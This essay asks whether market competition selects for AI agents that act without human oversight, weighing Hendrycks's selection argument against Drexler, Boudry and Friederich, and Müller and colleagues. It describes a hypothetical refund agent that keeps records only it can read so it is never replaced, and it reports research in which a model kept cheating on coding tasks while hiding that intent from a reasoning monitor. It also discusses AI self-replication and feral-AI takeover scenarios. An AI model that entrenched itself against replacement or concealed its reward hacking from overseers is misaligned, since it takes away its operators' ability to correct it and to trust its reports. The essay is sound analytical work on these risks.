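# Does Market Selection Favor Autonomous AI? Objections to the Evolutionary Analogy

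## The argument that competition selects for autonomous AI

Some economists and AI researchers argue that competition among firms works like natural selection. Profitable firms grow and others copy them, while unprofitable firms shrink or close. Over time, the practices of profitable firms become standard, even if no one intended that. This process is called market selection. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument implies that AI systems that act without human approval will spread, because firms that require approval will lose business to firms that don't.

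An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. An agent that pays out refunds itself is more autonomous than one that drafts them for a clerk to sign. Human oversight means a person's real power to review, correct or stop what the system does. A clerk who approves four hundred refunds an hour may have little of that power.

### Firms that survive without knowing why

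The economic half of the argument is the older one. In the 1940s, economists disagreed about whether businessmen set prices and hired workers at the levels that maximize profits in textbook theory. Survey evidence suggested that they used rules of thumb instead, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008). The economist Armen Alchian thought both sides overlooked the effect of uncertainty. He argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that every plan has a range of possible outcomes, and that these ranges overlap. One plan may have both a higher average profit and a larger chance of ruin than another, so a manager can't choose between them simply by aiming to maximize profits.

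Anyone can observe afterwards which firms made money. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," Alchian wrote. He illustrated the point with thousands of travelers who pick roads out of Chicago at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. An observer who knew where the gasoline was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers' reasoning. If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

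In a second illustration, closer to the AI case, wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average firm still ends up using less labor relative to capital, because the firms that happened to use less labor have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Much of the modern argument has the same form, with AI agents in place of capital and the people who approve the agents' actions in place of labor.

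A practice can spread in two ways, through the survival of the firms that use it and through imitation. Managers who can't work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly to avoid blame for an innovation that fails. Some copy badly, happen on a profitable variation, and are then copied themselves. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological comparison, he replied, as Levallois notes, that his theory did not depend on it. Imitation matters a good deal for AI because it can spread a practice throughout an industry without any firm closing.

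Because the test is positive profit, not maximum profit, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The selection argument therefore doesn't require anyone to want unsupervised AI or understand its effects. But the test also limits the argument, because a firm that earns less than its rivals and still covers its costs survives by Alchian's criterion. Selection also works only on what somebody has tried. Luck matters a lot too, so a firm's long survival may not reflect good judgment. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the loser of the first toss drew level, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years.

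In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximized their returns, because firms that stray far from doing so lose resources and drop out. The argument about AI does not depend on this conclusion, because it concerns which firms pull ahead, not whether the leaders have found the best possible policy.

### From firms to AI systems

Alchian's theory is about firms and their practices. A claim about what AI systems themselves will become needs an account of selection that applies to more than firms or animals. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave one in *The Units of Selection*, which reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute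 to later generations (heredity). The population evolves while all three principles hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most cited summary of the theory of evolution by natural selection.

The list does not include genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would also work. The scheme does not require a struggle over scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. An AI design could likewise come to dominate a booming market while every rival's sales were also rising. The scheme does require a choice of the unit of selection, the thing that people or circumstances keep, copy or discard. Here that unit might be a firm, a practice, a model design or a single running agent, and the choice matters a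 good deal to the argument.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, treats AI agents as the unit of selection and argues that they meet the conditions for natural selection. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt general models to their own tasks, producing many agents with different goals and limits. He expects heredity, which he calls retention, because developers build new systems out of old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Heredity requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, not an exact copy. Differential reproduction occurs because people adopt, copy and imitate some systems far more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost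 its users to Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

It is hard to quarrel with any of this, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Hendrycks leans on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Let z be the share of its actions that an AI system takes without asking anyone, w the number of successors modeled on that system, and w̄ the average of w. The first term is positive if systems that ask less get more successors. In the second term, Δz is the difference in z between a system and its successors, including any deliberate changes by the developers. If they retrain each new version to ask more often, the second term can cancel the first. Lewontin's conditions therefore show that some kind of selection is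 present, but not which way the average of z moves or how fast. Hendrycks concedes part of this when he writes that the open question is the intensity of the pressure, which depends on how quickly AI systems change, how many variants there are and how hard their makers and users compete.

Hendrycks expects competitive pressure to be intense and describes how it would remove oversight. In his account, people check an agent's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the checks start to look like waste. A company that used to give its advertising system detailed briefs finds that it can just ask for a new campaign based on what sold before. Open-ended tasks need wider powers, so the agent gets access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and perhaps authority to hire and fire. Companies that hold out lose to competitors, like a clothing maker that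 insists on manual looms. As historical evidence, Hendrycks cites the move from hand-written, inspectable programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue to deep learning, whose inner workings even its developers do not fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about approval steps, which a firm can keep or drop whatever kind of model it runs.

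The last step is the most contested. Hendrycks argues that the agents that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that propagate their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to one instructed "don't break the law", and more, so it should do better over many tasks. An agent so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. He argues that the usual sources of cooperation in nature don't help much, because reciprocity lasts only as long as humans have something to offer in return, and kinship would lead AI systems to favor one another. People choose which systems to copy, but he replies that competition largely dictates their choices.

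Extra options help an agent spread only where the gains from using them outweigh the fines, lost customers and angry owners, and where developers fail to notice and remove the behavior. Hendrycks allows for the fines in his story, where the unscrupulous agent risks getting caught when the penalty is smaller than the profit.

### Losing influence without selfish machines

The pessimistic conclusion does not depend on that last step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same pressure, under which firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that cede control, but it focuses on how far the economy, culture and the state still depend on people. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need them. An employer who needs workers has to offer terms they will accept, and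 a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them for long. If AI does the work, people lose this influence, even though each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require any AI system to seek power or coordinate with others to take it, so it avoids the weakest step in Hendrycks's argument. It instead assumes that people who see their influence shrinking won't organize effectively to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds the process up.

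### Two firms with the same agent

Both accounts assume that the firm with less oversight wins. Whether it does depends on each firm's costs and income. For example, two firms might use the same AI agent to handle refund requests for online shops. The reviewing firm pays staff to approve each decision, while the delegating firm lets the agent's decisions take effect without review.

The figures in this example are invented. The agent costs 10 cents per request to run. A review takes three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, so it costs $2. The agent makes a mistake on one request in a hundred, each mistake costs the firm $150, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. The table also includes a variant in which the firm can identify the riskiest tenth of requests in advance, that tenth contains 80% of the mistakes, and staff review only those requests.

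| Cost per request | Agent | Review | Mistakes that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review every request | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.30 | $2.40 |
| Staff review nothing | $0.10 | $0.00 | $1.50 | $1.60 |
| Staff review the riskiest tenth | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.54 | $0.84 |

The delegating firm beats the firm that reviews everything by 80 cents. In general it has lower costs whenever

cost of a review > error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

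which here means $2.00 against $1.20. With these figures the firms break even when a mistake costs $250. If the agent improves until it errs only once in a thousand requests, the break-even point rises to $2,500. This is the strongest consideration in favor of the selection argument: as agents get more reliable, universal review gets harder to justify on cost, unless firms respond by handing the agents decisions with more at stake. But the cheapest firm in the table still employs reviewers. If firms can sort risky actions from safe ones, competition pushes them toward less oversight and not necessarily toward none.

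The delegating firm can have lower costs without displacing the reviewing firm. If the shops pay $3 per request, the reviewing firm clears 60 cents, the delegating firm clears $1.40, and by Alchian's criterion both survive. To take over, the delegating firm has to use its advantage. It could cut its price to $2.20, at which the reviewing firm would lose 20 cents on every request, or it could use its higher profits to expand. Other firms could also notice those profits and copy it. The advantage disappears, however, if the shops would pay 80 cents more for a human check. It also depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. If half of the $150 falls on the shops' customers and never comes back to the firm as a claim or a lost contract, the delegating firm's lead grows from 80 cents to $1.40, though neither firm has become more efficient.

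Because selection acts on realized profits, delegation can spread for a while even where it saves nothing on average. Suppose each request also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an error that costs $1 million, and that reviewers catch 80% of these errors too. Average costs with and without review are then equal, at $2.60 per request. But a delegating firm with 100,000 requests a year has about a 60% chance of going five years without such an error. If it does, its books will show the same 80-cent lead per request as before, or $400,000 over the five years, and competitors may copy the firm because they can see its profits but not the risk it took.

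### Three claims that come apart

The refund example bears on only one of the selection argument's claims. Claim A is that firms that delegate more to AI outgrow the rest, and the delegating firm does so if costs, errors and prices turn out favorably. Its growth spreads the practice of not checking the agent's work, but no AI design gains on any other, because both firms run the same agent.

Claim B is that AI designs that need less supervision spread. To illustrate this claim, the example must include two equally accurate agents on the market, one that stops to consult a person on every tenth request and one that stops on every hundredth. If buyers prefer the agent that asks less, and developers base the next generation on it, Lewontin's conditions hold for designs. Claim B can be true while claim A is false, because no firm outgrows another if they all switch agents in the same month. The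 reverse is also possible if firms remove approval steps around models that haven't changed.

Claim C is that the AI systems that spread become self-interested. A self-interested agent might, for example, keep the refund records in a form only it can read so that the firm never replaces it. For selection to favor such behavior, it would have to differ between designs, carry over into their successors, and still give a net advantage after the firm's countermeasures. The refund figures provide no evidence on any of these conditions.

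Alchian's theory supplies a mechanism for claim A, and because it includes imitation, it explains how delegation can spread even among firms that all grow at the same rate. Kulveit and colleagues need only claim A, though claim B would speed up the process they describe. Hendrycks needs all three claims, because in his account competition first leads people to delegate decisions to AI systems, then spreads the systems that work best unsupervised, and finally favors those that look after themselves. But he defines selfishness so broadly that an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish, and in that sense claim C follows almost automatically from successful automation. The alarming forms of selfishness are deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power. To show that competition favors these, he needs the further premise that they help a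 system spread even when people are trying to get rid of it.

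## Whether firms and AI systems evolve as organisms do

Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's comparison of markets with natural selection within two years, arguing in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that firms are too unlike organisms for the comparison to explain anything. Several writers have since made similar objections about AI systems. These objections affect the three claims to different degrees, and claim C is by far the most vulnerable.

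### Penrose's objections to Alchian

Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose distinguished two uses of analogy. Some analogies only make a dull explanation easier to picture, and she thought nobody could do without them. Others serve as the explanation itself, and these need some reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. She thought Alchian's use of natural selection was of the second kind and lacked such a reason.

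One reason was that firms have no counterpart to genetic inheritance. A manager who copies a rival's way of working has only a rough impression of it and different staff to carry it out. This barely weakens claim A, since a practice can spread through rough copies as long as they also make money. The objection is almost reversed for AI systems, which can inherit more than organisms do. Developers can copy a model exactly, and they can also pass on what it learned in use by training its successor on the results, whereas genes transmit almost nothing that a parent learned. In the theoretical model of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), adaptation is faster when acquired improvements are passed on than under Darwinian evolution, provided that learning works well enough, and faster still if the AI system also generates and selects its own variants.

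Penrose also objected that the biological comparison leaves out human motives. A firm enters an industry or expands because somebody wants the profits. This is true, and in the refund example the delegating firm displaces nobody if its owners are content to pocket the extra profit. But many owners want to grow, and Penrose later treated the search for profits as the driving force in her own theory of the firm. So the objection adds a condition to claim A that markets usually meet.

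Her third point was that firms choose deliberately and can change their environment. Alchian's travelers can pick a road but can't move the gasoline station. A firm that reviews refunds can persuade shops that a human check is worth 80 cents, and a delegating firm can write contracts that leave the shops with the losses. The market therefore doesn't just sort firms by how well they fit existing conditions, so we can't predict the outcome from today's costs. But we also can't tell from her point which way firms will change those conditions.

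Alchian replied in 1953 that he had used biology only to make his theory clearer, and that the theory stood without it. He was right about his own theory, because the story of the travelers doesn't depend on genes. Anyone defending claim A can give the same reply, since that claim relies only on profit and imitation. Hendrycks can't give it as easily for claim C. He bases his expectation that AI systems will become selfish on what natural selection has done to living things, so his argument requires AI development to resemble biological evolution in whatever respects made organisms selfish.

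Penrose also worried about the politics of biological analogies. She wrote that they surround the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability", and she cited John D. Rockefeller's remark that the growth of a large business is merely survival of the fittest. According to Levallois, late in life she praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

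### What selection acts on in machine learning

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) objects that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Training adjusts parameters, the numbers inside a model, and favors changes that reduce the model's errors on its tasks. Researchers keep an architecture, the general layout of a model, if models built that way learn efficiently and perform well. They keep a training procedure if it reliably produces useful models. A system gains no advantage at any of these levels from having kept itself running.

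Every animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that each lived long enough to reproduce, so natural selection has built self-preservation into everything animals do. An operator, however, can delete an AI system and restart it from a file a month later without any loss to the design. Drexler adds that many AI products are loose assemblies in which dozens of models may start up for a single task and then disappear. It is hard to say what such a system would protect if it tried to preserve itself.

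None of this affects claim B. The refund agent that asks less often can spread without any drive for self-preservation, even if every shop shuts down every copy at closing time.

Claim C is different. An agent that keeps the refund records in a form only it can read may well last longer at that shop. But training rewards correct decisions about refunds, and unreadable records don't make those decisions any better. The agent's long life there would affect the next design only through something the developers do, such as training new agents on the behavior of agents whose customers renewed their contracts. Some customers renew because an agent is good and others because it is hard to remove, so the training data would include both kinds of agent.

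Drexler denies only that survival drives emerge by default. In a footnote he lists ways AI systems might still come to preserve themselves, including learning through long interaction with an environment, imitation of the people in the training text (who mostly want to stay alive), and "economic optimisation pressures on AI/corporate entities (beware!)". The last is very close to the mechanism Hendrycks relies on. Drexler's argument also fits training better than what happens after release, when customers keep or discard whole agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, replacing bankrupt agents with new ones that ran on altered copies of profitable agents' instructions.

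In a revised version of the essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that the burden of proof is lopsided. People who think capable AI must be dangerous are making a claim about all capable AI, so one way of building capable systems that stay steerable is enough to refute them. This is a fair reply to that claim, but the selection argument is about which designs spread. To answer it, the steerable design must also be able to compete with cheaper or faster ones.

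### Dogs and their breeders

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this comparison into a reply to Hendrycks. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs reproduce more than others, so dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions as fully as wolves do. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that we can't predict selfishness from these conditions alone, because it depends on who controls reproduction. When people control it, the population is domesticated, and its traits depend on what those people want.

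Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches definitions of selection partway through, first showing that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which cover breeding, and then predicting traits that come from blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between breeding and blind selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for what kind of creature results. Their criticism of the step from the conditions to selfishness seems right to me, and it means Hendrycks needs a separate argument that market competition works like blind selection.

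Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated so far because people decide what to build and release. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers will probably also weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. But domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects the most lethal of its AI systems would be domesticating them in the same technical sense.

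Domestication also gives no reason to doubt claim B. Shepherds have bred dogs that can gather sheep with few commands, since a dog that needs constant direction saves little work. If AI buyers want to save labor, they will select for agents that need less supervision, even though they fully control which designs survive.

AI development also differs from biological evolution in that developers borrow freely from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker when lines of descent are this tangled. I think this depends on the trait. Borrowing helps spread a feature that users like, because every developer can adopt it without waiting for one lineage to win. It does much less to spread a trait that benefits only the system that has it, since no developer has a reason to copy it. So borrowing weakens claim C and, if anything,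 strengthens claim B.

A clever AI system might work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this worry is close to circular, because a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them. They add that for deception to evolve in a Darwinian way, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The second reply is stronger than the first because Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where variation comes from, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out. If some models pick up a measure of self-preserving behavior from human text, the trait can persist without selection having created it, as long as selection doesn't remove it.

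### Breeding from outward behavior

Whether selection would remove such a trait became the main subject of an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It began in April with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The distinction matches Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and blind evolution. The disagreement is about how reassuring it is that AI development is still a breeder scenario.

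Müller and colleagues take very little reassurance from animal and plant breeding, because breeders have selected for traits that don't affect their ability to control reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no harder to fence in. AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity, and increasing it may erode their control. A caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes this argument.

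Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that greater ability doesn't give an AI system a wish to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before. The example does show that skill alone doesn't make a system harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents Hendrycks describes have bank accounts and can direct other AI systems. Such an agent could become hard to control even without a wish to escape, because nobody can follow what it is doing.

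The journal then published a shorter version of Boudry's case with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even with humans in charge, because evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Evaluators will judge a system by its outward behavior, without knowing what produces it, and tests of behavior are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. For example, the refund agent that makes a million-dollar error on one request in a million has a 99% chance of getting through a test of 10,000 requests without making that error. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

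In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people will probably see only the surface of AI systems and that this is "not without risk". But he says the same was true of all domestication until recently, and that breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing the genetics. As an example of what can go wrong, *The Selfish Machine?* cites potato breeders, who often ended up with poisonous plants when a dormant gene became active again.

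The history of breeding is less reassuring here than Boudry suggests. Dog breeders could select on temperament because a dog that behaves well around its owner for years is very probably a good-tempered dog. Selecting AI systems on visible behavior can remove the signs of bad behavior without removing the behavior itself. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI researchers deliberately produced this effect. They penalized a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model largely stopped stating such intentions, but it went on cheating and hid its intent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked.

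This is a problem for one of Boudry's main assurances, that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining the model, so deception lowers a system's chances of leaving successors. Retraining has that effect only if it removes the deception and not just the signs of it. Still, the experiment doesn't establish claim C. The change happened during training, not over generations of competing designs, and hiding cheating on a coding task may serve only to get a better score. The researchers also detected the hidden cheating, and they advise developers against putting strong optimization pressure on written reasoning. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that developers can misjudge the traits they are breeding into AI systems, but weak evidence about whether those systems will be selfish.

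### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that the breeder analogy only holds if somebody is in charge. Where developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, the model is easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a downstream platform may then select for whatever holds users' attention or gets past filters. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

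Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always happened without central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about them, and no central program produced the medieval varieties of crops. Dogs vary so much because their owners wanted different things, so having many selectors should make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. When people select AI for offensive purposes, he says, the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution.

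This works well against claim C, where buyers of AI have no common wish for agents that look after themselves, but it does nothing against claim B. Dog owners disagreed about size, coat and speed, but hardly any wanted a dog that bit the family. Buyers of AI can likewise disagree about nearly everything and still all prefer an agent that interrupts them less often.

### AI that goes feral

All of these writers, including Boudry and Friederich, would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems competed for survival and copied themselves without human supervision over many generations. Boudry and Friederich say that such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They argue against Hendrycks that market competition among companies is not a process of this kind.

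Experiments with digital organisms give some idea of how software might evolve without human direction. In Tierra, a computer simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites and arms races have evolved without anyone designing them. Müller and colleagues see some current AI methods as moving toward this kind of evolution. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems used in the tests, so people still decide what counts as success. His argument is stronger on this example, though a system that rewrites its own coding methods leaves its human breeders with less to do.

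In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. They say this is not yet a result of evolution. Evolution would also need copies that differ in ways their own copies inherit, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of such variation. But the experiments do suggest that AI systems no longer lack the technical ability to reproduce by themselves.

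Müller and colleagues point out that widespread use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, and that any imperfect attempt to eliminate evolving AI would likewise favor the versions best at evading it. Boudry accepts this, and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. But because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he expects a long arms race between feral AI and the obedient systems that hunt it, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. In a footnote, he acknowledges early humans as an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction, but he says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems staying obedient and roughly as capable as the feral ones.

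Penrose feared that biological language would make people treat an outcome as inevitable, but in this debate it has led to calls for regulation. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation and propose banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry supports the ban, though he objects to the precautionary principle they invoke. A ban must define what it covers, however, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody has defined the distinction between breeders and ecosystems in terms a regulator could measure.

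The line may also be hard to hold for commercial reasons. Starting another copy of an agent is a consequential action like any other, and an obvious one for a busy firm to stop approving by hand. Managers might first let the refund agent start extra copies of itself during the holiday rush, then let it adjust each copy's instructions, and later let it keep whichever versions handle the most requests. Each step is a small case of claim B, and after the last one the agent copies, changes and selects its own versions within a budget the managers set.

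## What markets select for, and how fast

Milton Friedman applied his survival argument to investors as well as to firms. In 1953 he argued that speculators who act on mistaken beliefs lose money to people with better judgment and eventually disappear from the market. If he was right, markets correct overconfidence by themselves, and firms that trust an AI agent too much won't last. Economists have since worked out when this argument holds. Most of their models are about investors, whose wealth is easier to track mathematically than a firm's fortunes. But a firm that stops checking its agent's work is also betting on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much they cost.

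### Mistaken investors who earn more

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models noise traders, investors who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. The model has two assets that pay the same dividend. One has a fixed price, while the other's price depends on what buyers will pay. Noise traders misjudge the second asset's future price by an amount that changes unpredictably. Sophisticated investors know the two assets pay the same dividend. But if they buy the second asset when it is cheap, they may have to sell when the noise traders have become even more pessimistic, so they bet against the noise traders only cautiously.

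The noise traders have therefore made a safe asset risky, and its price falls until the return compensates people for the risk of holding it. If noise traders are somewhat too optimistic on average, they hold more of this asset than anyone else and collect most of the compensation:

noise traders' extra return = b − (1 + r)² × (b² + v) / (2γμv)

Here b is the noise traders' average optimism, v is the variance of their opinions, r is the dividend, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and μ is the noise traders' share of the population. The first b is the gain from holding more of the risky asset. The b² appears because very optimistic buyers push up the price they pay, and the v beside it appears because noise traders tend to buy when other noise traders are buying. The v in the denominator helps noise traders, because their erratic opinions deter people who would otherwise bet against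 them. The result is positive only for moderate optimism, so pessimists and extreme optimists earn less than sophisticated investors.

De Long and colleagues themselves warn that a higher average return doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose an investor's wealth is equally likely to rise by 80% or fall by 60% each year. The average gain is 10% a year, but one good year and one bad year leave 72 cents of every dollar. After many years the investor is almost certainly poor, but average wealth keeps growing because there is a tiny chance of enormous wealth.

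*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models investors who misjudge how much returns vary. These investors take excessive risks and consume more than rational investors do, yet with probability close to one they eventually hold a large share of total wealth. But the model assumes that they don't affect prices. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) objects that such investors aren't really trading with anyone. If they came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational investors might profit by taking the other side of their trades.

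### When the accurate investor wins

Friedman's argument holds up much better when prices respond to trading. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a broad class of economies. Their proof requires complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, and an economy whose total wealth stays within a fixed limit.

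Under these conditions people give up claims on futures they think unlikely in exchange for claims on futures they expect. An investor with false beliefs gradually trades away the future that actually arrives. How much anyone dislikes risk makes no difference in the long run, and only beliefs and patience matter. In *The Market Organism*, also from 2006, Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

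survival index = log(patience) − relative entropy of the truth with respect to the investor's beliefs

Patience is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight an investor gives to the next period compared with this one. Relative entropy measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the probability the investor gives it. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, that investor's share of consumption shrinks toward zero.

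For example, two investors might bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Each round they spend part of their wealth and bet the rest, and the bets on the winning side share the pot. Both have logarithmic utility, which makes them bet a fraction of their wealth equal to their patience and divide it in proportion to their beliefs. The accurate investor bets equally on heads and tails, while the mistaken investor thinks heads has a 60% chance and splits the money 60 to 40.

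If both investors save the same fraction, a head multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the rival's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, so its natural logarithm falls by an average of about 0.020 per round, which equals the relative entropy. At that rate, the mistaken investor's relative wealth typically halves every 34 rounds.

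Now suppose the mistaken investor saves 98% of wealth each round and the accurate investor saves 95%. The extra saving is worth log(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031 per round, which more than offsets the error. The mistaken investor's index is −0.041 and the rival's is −0.051, so the mistaken investor ends up with nearly everything, and the market's odds on heads settle at 60% even though the coin is fair. Luck can keep the mistaken investor behind for many rounds. If the two start with equal wealth, the chance of this is about 30% after 100 rounds and about 5% after 1,000.

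Incomplete markets can favor mistaken beliefs even when all investors are equally patient. In one case that Blume and Easley describe, irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset so far that rational investors choose to save less, and as a result the rational investors eventually disappear.

### What this means for firms that delegate

For a firm, the counterpart to saving is reinvestment. A delegating firm that underestimates its agent's mistakes can still outgrow a reviewing firm with better judgment if its owners reinvest profits while the reviewing firm's owners take dividends. In a complete market, rational investors profit from a rival's misjudgment by betting against it, but the reviewing firm cannot easily do this. If the delegating firm's agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous error, the reviewing firm earns nothing from knowing this until the error happens.

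Models of firms support this caution. Blume and Easley recount Dutta and Radner's result that firms which maximize expected profits for their owners aren't the most likely to survive. Such firms pay out so much in dividends that a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt them. Efficient firms can also lose to inefficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between them, and this can reverse their ranking by profit.

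That could happen with the refund agents. When reviewers earn $40 an hour, reviewing every request costs more than delegating. But if so many firms dismissed their reviewers that the wage fell below $24, reviewing every request would cost less.

The growth of firms that delegate heavily is therefore weak evidence that they have judged the risks correctly. Nor is it evidence that they will fail later, since the mistaken investor in the coin example wins permanently. Claim A can be true even if these firms are wrong about their agents.

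### A market of language models

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes Hendrycks for offering no formal model of selection among AI systems. It suggests that any such model should include the fact that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that they can write contracts that give AI systems incentives, as they do with employees.

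Pilgrim and colleagues have since built a simulated market, and the results depended entirely on what the market paid for. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, which combined two multiplications of five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new agent took its place, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

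In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over the 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, and average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. At 160 tokens the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, though its ancestors had lost more.

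When the second market favored short answers, accuracy fell, though nobody paid for wrong answers as such. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, and in every condition agents that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of about 0.8. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread, and in eight of the ten runs every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

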